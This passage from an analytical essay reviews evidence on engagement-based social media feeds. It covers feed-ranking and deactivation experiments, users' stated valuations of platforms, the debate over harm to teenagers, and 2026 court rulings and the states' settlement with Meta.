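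After the election, people whose feeds toned down extreme users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Brady argues that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users "may be overstated". That may be true of Bluesky, but its users lean left, so it may not be true of other platforms. The engagement-based feed was also an imitation, and Meta or X can probably predict what people will enjoy much better than a university team can.

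In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found a larger drop in engagement. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. For a random group of them, it hid posts and comments that at least two in ten people would likely consider rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Jiménez-Durán reports in ProMarket that over six weeks these participants spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook. They also saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, about the same as the drop Gauthier and colleagues estimated for turning off X's algorithm, although the two indexes aren't identical.

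The participants made up for some of this by spending more time on other social media, such as Reddit. Their own posts became less toxic. The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as before, even though the participants couldn't see or react to most of it for six weeks. This suggests that users would find it hard to get rid of toxic posts just by ignoring them.

Less time on Facebook might mean that people had lost something they enjoyed or escaped something that held their attention against their better judgement. To find out, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts in future. If people value what they click on, they should ask for less money to read more of it. The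 results were mixed, but some toxic posts attracted clicks while leaving people worse off by this measure, as one would expect from moreish content in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

Some of the experiments found an effect on polarization and others didn't, and much of the difference probably comes from what they changed. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared an algorithm with a chronological feed, which is less angry in some respects but can also contain more politics. Piccardi and colleagues, and most of the rankings Stray and colleagues tested, targeted hostile or conciliatory posts directly. The evidence suggests that the kind of political content people see has a small effect on how they feel about the other party, and that turning off an algorithm is a poor way to change that content.

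The effects are also small enough to miss. Gauthier and colleagues describe their result on partisanship and polarization as a precise zero, but their statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.035 SD in either direction. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD. The indexes differ, but Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size on X in 2023.

The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In their audit, Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers feel worse about the other party while they were reading them. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hiding hostile posts changed feelings towards the other party by 3.2 degrees when measured inside the feed, but by 2.1 degrees in the survey afterwards, and the effect on anger had disappeared by then. A person might feel angry at a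 post every day for years without becoming much more partisan.

Researchers often translate these effects into years. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees per year over the last four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of the increase. The fall is small compared with the total increase, which is about 24 degrees at that rate, though expressing it in years makes it sound large. The rise also began long before anyone had a social media feed. Even if the effect were several times larger on phones and across a whole platform, ranking would account for a modest part of the problem. But few ways of reducing polarization are as cheap to apply to hundreds of millions of people. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods, mostly one-off exercises, reduced it by an average of 5.4 degrees, but it is doubtful whether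 those gains last or whether anyone could deliver them to whole populations.

None of the experiments that measured well-being found that changing the feed affected it. Platforms have also found that even large changes to ranking have little effect on such measures. These results might mean that ranking has little to do with the harm some people attribute to social media, or that the harm comes from having the app at all, which researchers can test only by [getting people to leave the platform](#).

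### Does a cheap improvement count against the proxy?

Stray and colleagues argue that we can't assume every platform is on the "Pareto frontier" between what is good for society and what is good for business, where a platform can't do better on one without doing worse on the other. X doesn't appear to be on it, since most of the rankings they tested increased time spent there and also seemed to reduce polarization.

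A critic of the platforms could conclude that companies keep a bad proxy even though they don't need it. If so, the market isn't correcting a mistake that companies could fix while losing very little, which is what the claim of entrenchment predicts. This could happen for ordinary reasons. A team might reject a better ranking after a two-week test, as Facebook and YouTube could easily have done with changes whose benefits appeared only after months. Or nobody might look for a better ranking, because no one at the company is responsible for polarization. Some of the hostility might also come from a badly chosen setting, as Bier's account of ragebait on X suggests.

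A defender of the platforms could instead conclude from the same results that engagement was never far from what users want. Researchers spent years designing alternatives and ran the best of them for six months. They found no improvement in well-being, and users reported a slightly worse experience. If engagement-based ranking were seriously failing people, one might expect experts to have found a feed that users liked better.

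This defence doesn't account for the experts' goals. Four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarization and the other to increase knowledge of the news, so none was meant to find the feed that served each user best. Reading about the other party's reasonable members can benefit society even if the reader enjoys the feed less. Brady and colleagues were also trying to make the feed more representative, and their participants happened to enjoy it more. A fair test of the defence would require people to spend months with a feed ranked by what they said they wanted, and no one in these experiments did.

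The small change in engagement doesn't support either side by itself. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, two feeds can hold a user for equally long and still differ considerably in value to that user. Deciding between the two sides would require separate measures of users' interests, and in the experiments so far, these have either given mixed results or been too crude to detect much.

Hiding toxic posts is a harder case for both the critic and the defender, because it does reduce engagement. Facebook would give up a lot of revenue if 9% of its users' time went elsewhere, so it has a reason to keep optimizing for engagement. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if it makes them spend more time there. Harmful content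 makes people less willing to pay for a subscription, so a platform that charges for one has no such incentive unless people need to be on it because others are.

The move to Reddit makes this worse. If only one platform hides toxic posts, it loses some of its users' time to competitors and gets none of the benefit when its users behave better elsewhere. Competition can then help keep the proxy in place.

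The case that platforms are keeping a bad proxy for no good reason is therefore strongest for partisan hostility on X, where a better ranking doesn't seem to reduce engagement. On Facebook, the same rankings slightly reduced the time people spent, and hiding toxic posts reduced it much more. A platform could settle much of the remaining disagreement by ranking a random group's feeds by their stated preferences for a year, on phones as well as computers, and then asking them which feed they want to keep.

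## Experiments that remove the platform, and what users say it is worth

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a few weeks and compare them with users who stay. Leaving is a much bigger change than seeing the same app's posts in a different order, so its effects are more likely to show up in a survey about people's lives. Researchers must also first find out how much money it would take to get users to leave. The experiments therefore show both how people feel without the platform and what they say it is worth, and the two kinds of evidence conflict.

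### A few weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The best-known experiment took place before the US midterm elections of 2018. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to stay off it for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers continued with the 61% who would accept less than $102. Of these, 580 deactivated their accounts and 1,081 formed the comparison group, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020).

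The people who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. They were also happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The improvement was 25 to 40% of what people typically get from therapy, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein reports in a review of this research, *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026). After the month ended, they still used Facebook less than before.

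Allcott and colleagues ran a far larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 election, involving 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off the platform for six weeks and received $150, while the rest stayed off for one week and received $25. The researchers then asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one index.

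Both groups had quit for a while, so both could think of themselves as taking a break from social media. This partly answers Meta's objection to Project Mercury, that people who expect to feel better without Facebook will say they do. But people who had been away for six weeks still knew they had.

The results look small beside the comparisons that the researchers offer:

| | Difference in emotional state (SD) |
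|---|---|
| Five extra weeks without Facebook | 0.060 |
| Five extra weeks without Instagram | 0.041 |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 |
| Decline among young people, 2008 to 2022 (on a different index) | 0.37 |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats in the study | 0.48 |

An effect of 0.060 SD would put the average person who left Facebook ahead of about 52% of those who came back early, instead of 50%. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold once they allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Leaving Facebook seemed to benefit mainly people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

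Phone tracking data show that most of the time people had spent on Facebook, and all of the time they had spent on Instagram, moved to other apps. So the experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps. If people spent much of that time on TikTok or YouTube, both groups were still looking at feeds ranked by engagement, and the result would leave out any harm that such feeds share.

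Both experiments also excluded the people who valued the platform most. The 2018 experiment left out the 39% who wanted more than about $100 to leave, and the 2020 experiment left out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week. These people might have benefited less from leaving, or they might have been the ones who most needed a break.

### What the smaller trials add

Psychologists have run dozens of smaller trials, which usually ask students to quit or cut down on social media for one to three weeks. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 of them, with 5,544 participants, in *The effects of social media restriction*. They found an average improvement in well-being of 0.17 SD, which they call "only weak support" for restricting social media. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also found a small benefit across 20 trials. A more recent review of 35 studies,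 *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, found larger average benefits of 0.22 SD for depressive symptoms, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being, although the well-being figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63.

Reviewers have reached different conclusions from much the same trials. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 studies and concluded that the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that this analysis ignored how long people stayed off social media, and they found benefits when they reanalysed the data. The review of 35 studies also found that longer breaks reduced depressive symptoms more.

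The averages from small trials are probably too high. The trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled had about 170 people each, and journals are less likely to publish trials that small when they show no effect. The 2020 experiment had more than six times as many people as all 32 trials combined, and its estimates are about a third and a quarter as large as theirs. Some of the difference could be real, since many of the small trials restricted several platforms at once and students may be more affected than other adults. But for adults, the safest conclusion seems to be that a short break has a modest benefit, nearer to 0.05 SD than to 0.3.

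### Mental health before there was a feed

These experiments test what happens when people give up a platform they have used for years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) instead studied what happened when Facebook arrived. It opened to US colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, so the researchers could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it and colleges that didn't have it yet. They found that Facebook made students' mental health worse. The comparison is fair only if mental health would otherwise have followed the same course at the early and late colleges, which nobody can check directly. A major advantage of the study is that Facebook reached a whole campus at once, so the estimate includes effects on students who didn't join.

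Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students looked up one another's profiles, and no software chose posts to keep them scrolling. If Facebook harmed them, engagement-based ranking was not the cause.

These studies are hard to use as evidence against the ranking proxy because deactivation experiments, like Project Mercury, remove the whole platform along with its feed. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that people whose friends, teams or workplaces organize on social media lose touch with them when they leave. The 2020 experiment let people keep Messenger and WhatsApp, but they still lost far more than a ranking formula.

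The 0.060 SD improvement is the net effect of all these gains and losses. Ranking might harm people by 0.16 SD while news from their friends benefits them by 0.10 SD. Or ranking might do no harm, and the whole effect might come from people comparing themselves with their friends. A deactivation experiment would produce the same result in both cases.

The experiments that changed only the ranking found no effect on well-being, which seems to favour the second possibility, but they may have been too small to detect one. If ranking accounts for a third of the effect of leaving Facebook, its effect is 0.02 SD. By the usual standards, a researcher would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, or somewhat fewer with good data on how people felt beforehand. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X had about 5,000 people in total.

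### The price of leaving alone

Defenders of the platforms can reply that mood surveys measure a product's worth poorly, and that it would be better to ask people what they would need in return for giving it up. Economists call the answer willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) used questions like this to argue that free digital services bring people large benefits that economic statistics miss. Collis and Eggers, in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, cite such research as evidence that social media creates a large consumer surplus, meaning value to users beyond what they pay.

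Researchers can use real money when they ask users what a platform is worth. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents saw a list of amounts and marked which ones they would accept to deactivate Instagram for a month. The researchers then randomly picked 1% of respondents and, for each of them, one amount from the list. Respondents who had accepted that amount could collect it by staying off Instagram for the month. This gives respondents a reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating their price may make them miss an offer they would have gladly taken, and understating it may get them an offer they don't want.

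A price of this kind deserves more weight than a click because the person setting it is thinking about the month ahead, which brings it closer to the judgement of the deliberate self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. People who had spent four weeks off Facebook in the 2018 experiment still wanted a median of $86 to stay off for another four. Sunstein multiplies this by about 250 million American users and gets $21.5 billion a month. This total is very rough, since the median price can be far from the average, but it would still be large after any plausible correction.

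However, the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Sunstein surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, the median Facebook user said they would pay $5 a month to keep using it but would have to be paid $99 a month to stop. People often ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Here they asked about twenty times as much, and the gap was similar for most of the nine platforms in the survey. In an earlier pilot, 46% of users said they would pay nothing for Facebook.

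Sunstein suggests that some users wouldn't pay for these platforms because they regard their time there as wasted, even though they choose to spend it that way. But users may also have given a low figure to protest the idea of being charged for something that has always been free. The high figure is doubtful too, because people naming a price to give up something they already have may not think about what else they could do with the money. So neither figure is a reliable measure of what Facebook does for people.

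The $86 is odd for another reason. On average, these people had just had a better month than usual without Facebook, yet they still asked to be paid to stay off it for another. They may have started from the $100 they had named before and adjusted it slightly. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice, or they may not have connected it with Facebook. The explanation most favourable to Facebook is that people want things from it other than a good mood. The people who left did know less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a little more anxiety to stay informed and in touch with their family. If so, the mood surveys understate what Facebook is worth to its users, but if one of the other explanations is right, the prices overstate it. Sunstein admits that nobody yet knows which is right.

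### Use that people would rather cut

The prices and the deactivation studies cover only two options, keeping a platform or giving it up entirely. Most users who are unhappy with their use want something in between. According to the study of self-control on Facebook mentioned above, people may want to scroll the feed less without losing a university group, or to stay off Facebook during exams but not during the holidays.

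In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much of this unwanted use there is. They paid some people to cut down for a while, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as expected if use is habit-forming. They also let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. People without self-control problems would have little reason to set such limits. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

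For someone who spends an hour a day on social media, that would be about 19 minutes, which a company that counts minutes will value the same as the other 41. The figure depends on the model, and people do not seem to regret more than two thirds of their use in this way. Still, it is evidence of divergence that doesn't rely on mood surveys, because it compares people's use with their own plans.

It also helps to reconcile the high prices with the complaints. If the first 41 minutes are worth a lot to this person and the last 19 are worth less than sleep, they would still be right to demand a large payment for giving up all 60. A willingness to accept $50 or $100 shows that some version of the product is better for them than losing it while everyone else keeps it, but not that the version they have is close to the best one. The argument from feeds doesn't depend on their being better off with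 no feed at all.

### The price of everyone leaving

All the prices so far assume that everyone else stays on the platform. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), asked more than 1,000 American college students what the platform would be worth to them if the others left too. They explain the results for a general audience in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

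The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it. They then gave a price for deactivating if the researchers were also asking all the other participants at their university to do so, in which case some presumably would. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. A negative number in the table means that the average user would pay for this to happen.

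| What the average user wants in return for four weeks of | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when others may leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

Judged by the first row, both apps are valuable, and about 90% of users put a positive value on them. The second row shows an ordinary network effect, in which TikTok is worth $16 less to its users when fewer people they know are on it. In the third row the values are negative, which means the average user of either app would pay for it to disappear from campus.

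The first and third rows together show how people can demand money to leave a product that they wish did not exist. Call the value of a campus without TikTok zero. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24 to the average user. That user wants $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off TikTok must be worth $55 less than that:

−$24 − $55 = −$79

Joining is therefore the sensible choice, because −$24 is better than −$79, even though everyone would be at zero if no one used the app. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for users and −$53 for someone who leaves alone. Most of the app's apparent value is in not being left out. This calculation uses only averages and assumes that students treated a dollar the same way in each question. But non-users' answers fit it, since 83% of those not on TikTok and 56% of those not on Instagram would pay something for the others to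 stop.

This weakens the guarantee that the freedom to quit seemed to provide. In the example of feeds X and Y, a user who quit went back to zero. But a user who quits ends up below zero if everyone they know is on the platform. A platform could then keep the average student as long as using it was worth more than −$79 to them, even if that student had perfect self-control and knew exactly what the app was worth.

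Bursztyn and colleagues also asked the students whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among users, 57% said yes for Instagram and 33% for TikTok. But the share of users who would pay to be rid of the platform was higher for TikTok (60%) than for Instagram (46%). Perhaps some TikTok users would welcome a month's break for the whole campus but not a permanent one. Some may also have been willing to pay because they thought the break would do their friends good. Only 5% wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison, so the students weren't simply complaining about technology.

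The researchers asked people who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which was the main motive for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The experiment covered students, who are probably more exposed to this sort of pressure than a 50-year-old who watches repair videos on YouTube. Like deactivation studies, it also measured the value of whole platforms. A trap could form around a chronological Instagram if everybody's friends were on it, and Facebook presumably had one in 2005. The trap can explain how a badly ranked feed might keep its users. Bursztyn and colleagues think regulators should concentrate on features, including algorithms, that make people more afraid of being left out, but the prices in their experiment can't show how much any one feature contributes.

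### The dispute over teenagers

Claims that social media harms people are most often about teenagers, the group on which the experiments provide the least evidence. According to ScienceBlog, a 2026 review by Lind found that none of 40 randomized experiments on restricting social media included anyone under 16. All the studies that Burnell and colleagues pooled sampled college students or adults.

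Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, of New York University, make the fullest case for harm in the World Happiness Report (2026). As NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains, they separate two questions. One is whether ordinary use is safe for an individual child, and the other is whether the arrival of smartphones and constant social media in the early 2010s caused the rise in mental illness that began then. They answer no to the first on the basis of seven kinds of evidence:

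- what young people report
- what parents, teachers and clinicians report
- internal company documents
- correlations at one point in time
- studies that follow children over several years
- experiments in cutting down
- natural experiments such as the rollout of Facebook

This case is strong because sources with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. One of them is a large review of studies that followed children over time. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health* (Dolan, 2026) reports its finding that heavier use of digital media, and of social media in particular, tended to go with more depression, behavioural problems and substance use.

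But several of the seven are weak on their own. Parents and teachers can see that a child is unhappy and on the phone without knowing which came first. Following children over time helps but doesn't settle the question. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data on adults, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. The blog Replication Index calls the chapter effective persuasion but "deeply problematic as science", complaining that Haidt acts as a prosecutor and asks readers to lower their standard of evidence.

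Another chapter of the same World Happiness Report gives a more mixed picture. Young people use social media in similar ways around the world, but their use is more strongly linked to how they rate their lives in English-speaking countries and Western Europe than elsewhere. Even there, the link does not account for the large falls in young people's well-being. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, going from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as going from heavy to light use of social media. Across 47 countries, the gain is six times as large. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) adds that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. By one estimate, though, the average adolescent uses it for two and a half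 hours a day. These findings are correlations, as Haidt's are, so anyone who rejects his on those grounds has the same reason to reject these.

Sceptics also argue that if quitting helps as little as the experiments suggest, social media can't have caused most of the decline. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives three reasons why this doesn't follow. First, the experiments test quitting, and a girl who has spent two years learning to compare herself with influencers may not stop when she deletes the app. Second, they last weeks, while children use social media for years. Third, only one person leaves. Her friends still use social media, share what they see there and arrange their lives around it, so it continues to affect her social life. Bursztyn and colleagues' prices are a reason to take the third point seriously, since the same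 students, on average, needed to be paid to leave alone but would pay to have their fellow students leave with them.

Felton does not endorse Haidt's view. If the experiments can't refute a large effect on a generation, they can't support one either, yet Haidt and Rausch count them as one of their seven kinds of evidence. On current evidence, it seems likely that heavy use makes some teenagers unhappier, but much less certain that social media explains most of the decline. The team led by the psychologist Candice Odgers goes further, arguing that bans for teenagers lack evidence and may carry risks, although one expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* notes that the team's article is not a systematic review and draws on two earlier meta-analyses.

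A national ban comes closer to the experiment Felton wants, because it also applies to a child's friends. Think Global Health's *The rise of social media bans* reports that three months after Australia's ban began, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with a social media account had fallen only from 52% to 42%. If giving up an account improved a child's mental health by 0.2 SD, and the ban had no effect on other children, that fall would raise the age group's average by just 0.02 SD. And while four in ten children still have accounts, those who have lost theirs may be in the same position as the student who quits TikTok when other students don't.

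## What it took to change the feeds: rivals, courts and regulators

By the time Australia's ban began, users and rival companies had had about a decade to push for better feeds. If competition corrects a bad proxy, a different kind of feed should have become popular, or the large platforms should have changed their ranking for fear that one would. There are a few signs of this, but TikTok, the most successful new competitor of the period, pushed the others towards feeds that depend even more on predicted engagement. Most of the changes meant to protect users came after lawsuits and new laws.

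### What competition did

Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016 and brought a chronological version back in 2022. Users couldn't make it their default, so they had to select it again each time they opened the app. X has a separate tab for its chronological feed, and 24% of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were using it.

Instagram's figures on hidden likes suggest that low take-up of an option is weak evidence of what people prefer, so low take-up of chronological feeds may not mean that everyone else prefers the algorithm. A chronological feed is also a poor alternative in some respects, as Facebook's 2018 test without ranking suggested. People may not want one and still want something better than engagement-based ranking.

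Bluesky offers more choice, because anyone can build a feed there and other users can subscribe to it. It had about 40 million registered accounts by late 2025, while Threads, the competitor to X that Meta launched in 2023, had 400 million monthly users. The gap mostly reflects the advantage of an existing network, since people could join Threads with their Instagram accounts. Bluesky still had some influence, of the kind that defenders of the market expect competition to have. While Bluesky was growing quickly in November 2024, Threads began testing custom feeds, and Mosseri announced that its ranking would give more priority to accounts people follow.

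BeReal, a French app that became popular in 2022, presented itself as a healthier kind of social media. Once a day it prompted everyone to post an unedited photo within two minutes. By design, users could see what their friends had posted in a few minutes, but this left the app little attention to sell to advertisers. TikTok and Instagram copied the format, BeReal's popularity faded, and a mobile games company bought it in 2024. BeReal was much like the competitor in the earlier example whose better feed held people for a third of the time. But BeReal may also have been a fad, so its decline doesn't prove that a healthier app can't survive.

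TikTok had a much larger effect. Its main feed selects short videos from any account, whether or not the viewer follows it, based on how the viewer responded to earlier ones. Meta and YouTube introduced their own versions, Reels and Shorts, from 2020. Reels at first earned less per minute than Meta's older formats, but Meta promoted it anyway because it was losing users' time to TikTok. In 2025 the judge in a US antitrust case against Meta found that posts from friends took up only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

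Zuckerberg presented Facebook's 2018 ranking change as a correction, away from passively watched video. Competition helped undo it, as TikTok's rivals copied the format that held attention best, whether or not people were glad afterwards that they had watched. People chose TikTok freely, and many enjoy short videos, but they were choosing between whole apps.

### The trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico

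In March 2026 the jury in the Los Angeles case in which Zuckerberg testified found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the young woman $6 million. The judge upheld the verdict, and Meta appealed. The case was a test for thousands of similar ones, but few of those have reached a jury. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. In October Meta settled with two more teenagers, one after jury selection had begun.

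A case in New Mexico dealt more directly with ranking. A jury first decided that Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. In August 2026 he ruled that they were, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm. (A $25 billion penalty against Meta in the same state, two months later, concerned privacy and hate speech.)

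The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) comes close to endorsing the claim that engagement diverges from users' interests. Judge Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to maximize engagement and that these features harm teenagers. He also noted that a platform can rank posts in other ways. Arvind Narayanan had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value, and could measure value over a longer period than it does in its usual short experiments.

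Yet although Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay for the effects of its ranking design, he did not order the company to change it. The judgment grants no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", in a passage that the blogger rawveg (2026) quotes in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*. The local radio station KANW (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly cited Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He had rejected Section 230 as a defence against the nuisance claim because the claim was about Meta's designs, not other people's posts.

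He also gave an economic reason for leaving infinite scroll and autoplay in place. Meta's competitors have such features too, so ordering Meta to change them would risk damaging it competitively "to an unreasonable extent", according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He thought that rules for the whole industry had to come from lawmakers or the executive branch. His decision suggests that competition can entrench a feature even when a judge thinks it is harming children.

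Biedscheid did order warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The limit would considerably affect the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, but most teenagers would never reach it. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

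A California law bars platforms from showing minors a personalized feed unless a parent consents. Meta (2025) sued to block the restrictions, arguing that a feed is a compilation of other people's speech and that the First Amendment protects Meta's right to edit it. If the courts agree, US legislatures will have trouble changing how feeds are ranked, even for minors.

### What a verdict can establish

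None of these cases settles the scientific dispute about harm. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether two companies' negligence had more likely than not harmed one person. Even a correct verdict wouldn't show how many other teenagers the apps have harmed. Lawsuits like this one also blame features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, so a verdict for the plaintiff doesn't show how much the ranking contributed to the harm.

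In the case that led to New Mexico's $375 million penalty, the judge told the jury to count the minors who used the platform because they hadn't been properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The penalty is therefore not a finding about mental health, because a company can mislead people about a risk even when nobody knows how large it is.

The later ruling does address causation. It describes Meta's platforms as "a cause" of a youth mental health crisis, makes Meta responsible only for its own contribution, and lists many other influences, from poverty to gun violence. The judgment includes an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward based this estimate on a review of earlier research and a 2023 survey, adjusted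 only for the other influences that the survey recorded. When Allcott and colleagues checked similar methods against an experiment, they found that the methods gave unreliable answers. Ward's estimate also covers all social media, including apps that Meta doesn't own.

The small average effects in experiments don't refute the plaintiffs' claims either. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* argues that looking at the average user is often misleading, because a small share of people account for a disproportionate share of use and the worst harm is concentrated among them. Suppose an app harms one user in fifty by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most of the feed experiments to detect, but the harm to that one user could justify a large award.

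### The states' settlement

The most extensive changes came from a settlement. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion, New Mexico had its own case, and Florida continued to sue (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). The maximum payment averages $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

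The agreement changes Facebook and Instagram for everyone under 18 in the participating states and territories. According to Meta (2026), the apps will limit teenagers to two hours a day across both and block them between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, which don't apply to direct messages. Teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and the apps will hide like counts and silence most notifications during school hours. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027, so it is too early to know whether they work.

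The agreement does less about ranking. Teenagers will keep the engagement-based feed unless they choose a non-personalized one or their parents require it, though Meta will remind them of the option from time to time. The California Attorney General, who signed the settlement, calls the non-personalized feed "an option". Some accounts suggest that teenagers will get it by default, probably because Meta says that they can choose it "as their default". The California law that Meta is fighting would make the non-personalized feed the starting point. Given how much defaults affected the hiding of likes, this difference could decide whether most teenagers or only a few leave the ranked feed.

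*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford University, who points out that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law, objects that the deal relies on parents instead of changing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and can require a plan to correct serious weaknesses. But the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

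A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to maximize engagement. In the earlier example, the worse feed, Y, kept the user for 60 minutes and X for 20. The platform still has a reason to prefer Y under a two-hour or one-hour limit, and would lose it only if the limit fell to 20 minutes or less. The limit protects teenagers who would otherwise have spent three or four hours on the apps, and such heavy use may well cause most of the harm, but it doesn't give Meta a reason to offer anyone a better feed.

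### Paying for rivals to change too

Meta will pay about 30% of the money, roughly $5 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and pay the states matching sums. Their agreement would also tighten Meta's own rules:

| Rule for under-18s | Meta alone | If YouTube and TikTok agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
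| How long both rules last | Five years | Ten years |

Under the stricter daily limit, a teenager who divides their time equally between the two apps could still spend two hours a day on them.

Meta's explanation is that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The company has an interest in saying this, but people who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment did spend all of that time on other apps. American teenagers also have other popular apps to move to. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 73% used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. If only one company limits use, it probably loses much of that time to competitors, and teenagers benefit less than they would if every app had the same limit.

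The clause suggests that competition keeps companies from acting alone, since Meta would apparently pay billions more to have its rivals bound by the same rules, but Meta could have had other motives. The rivals would also have to pay billions, which would suit Meta. Or Meta may have expected them to refuse, in which case it keeps the $5 billion and can blame them for the weaker limits. Keller, who has found no precedent for the clause, calls it a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors.

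Even as Meta explains it, the clause concerns limits on how long people use an app. A time limit is bound to reduce use among heavy users, but a better ranking might not. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had little effect on time spent, and Facebook eventually increased use by sending fewer notifications. Competition is therefore a better excuse for not limiting teenagers' time than for ranking by engagement.

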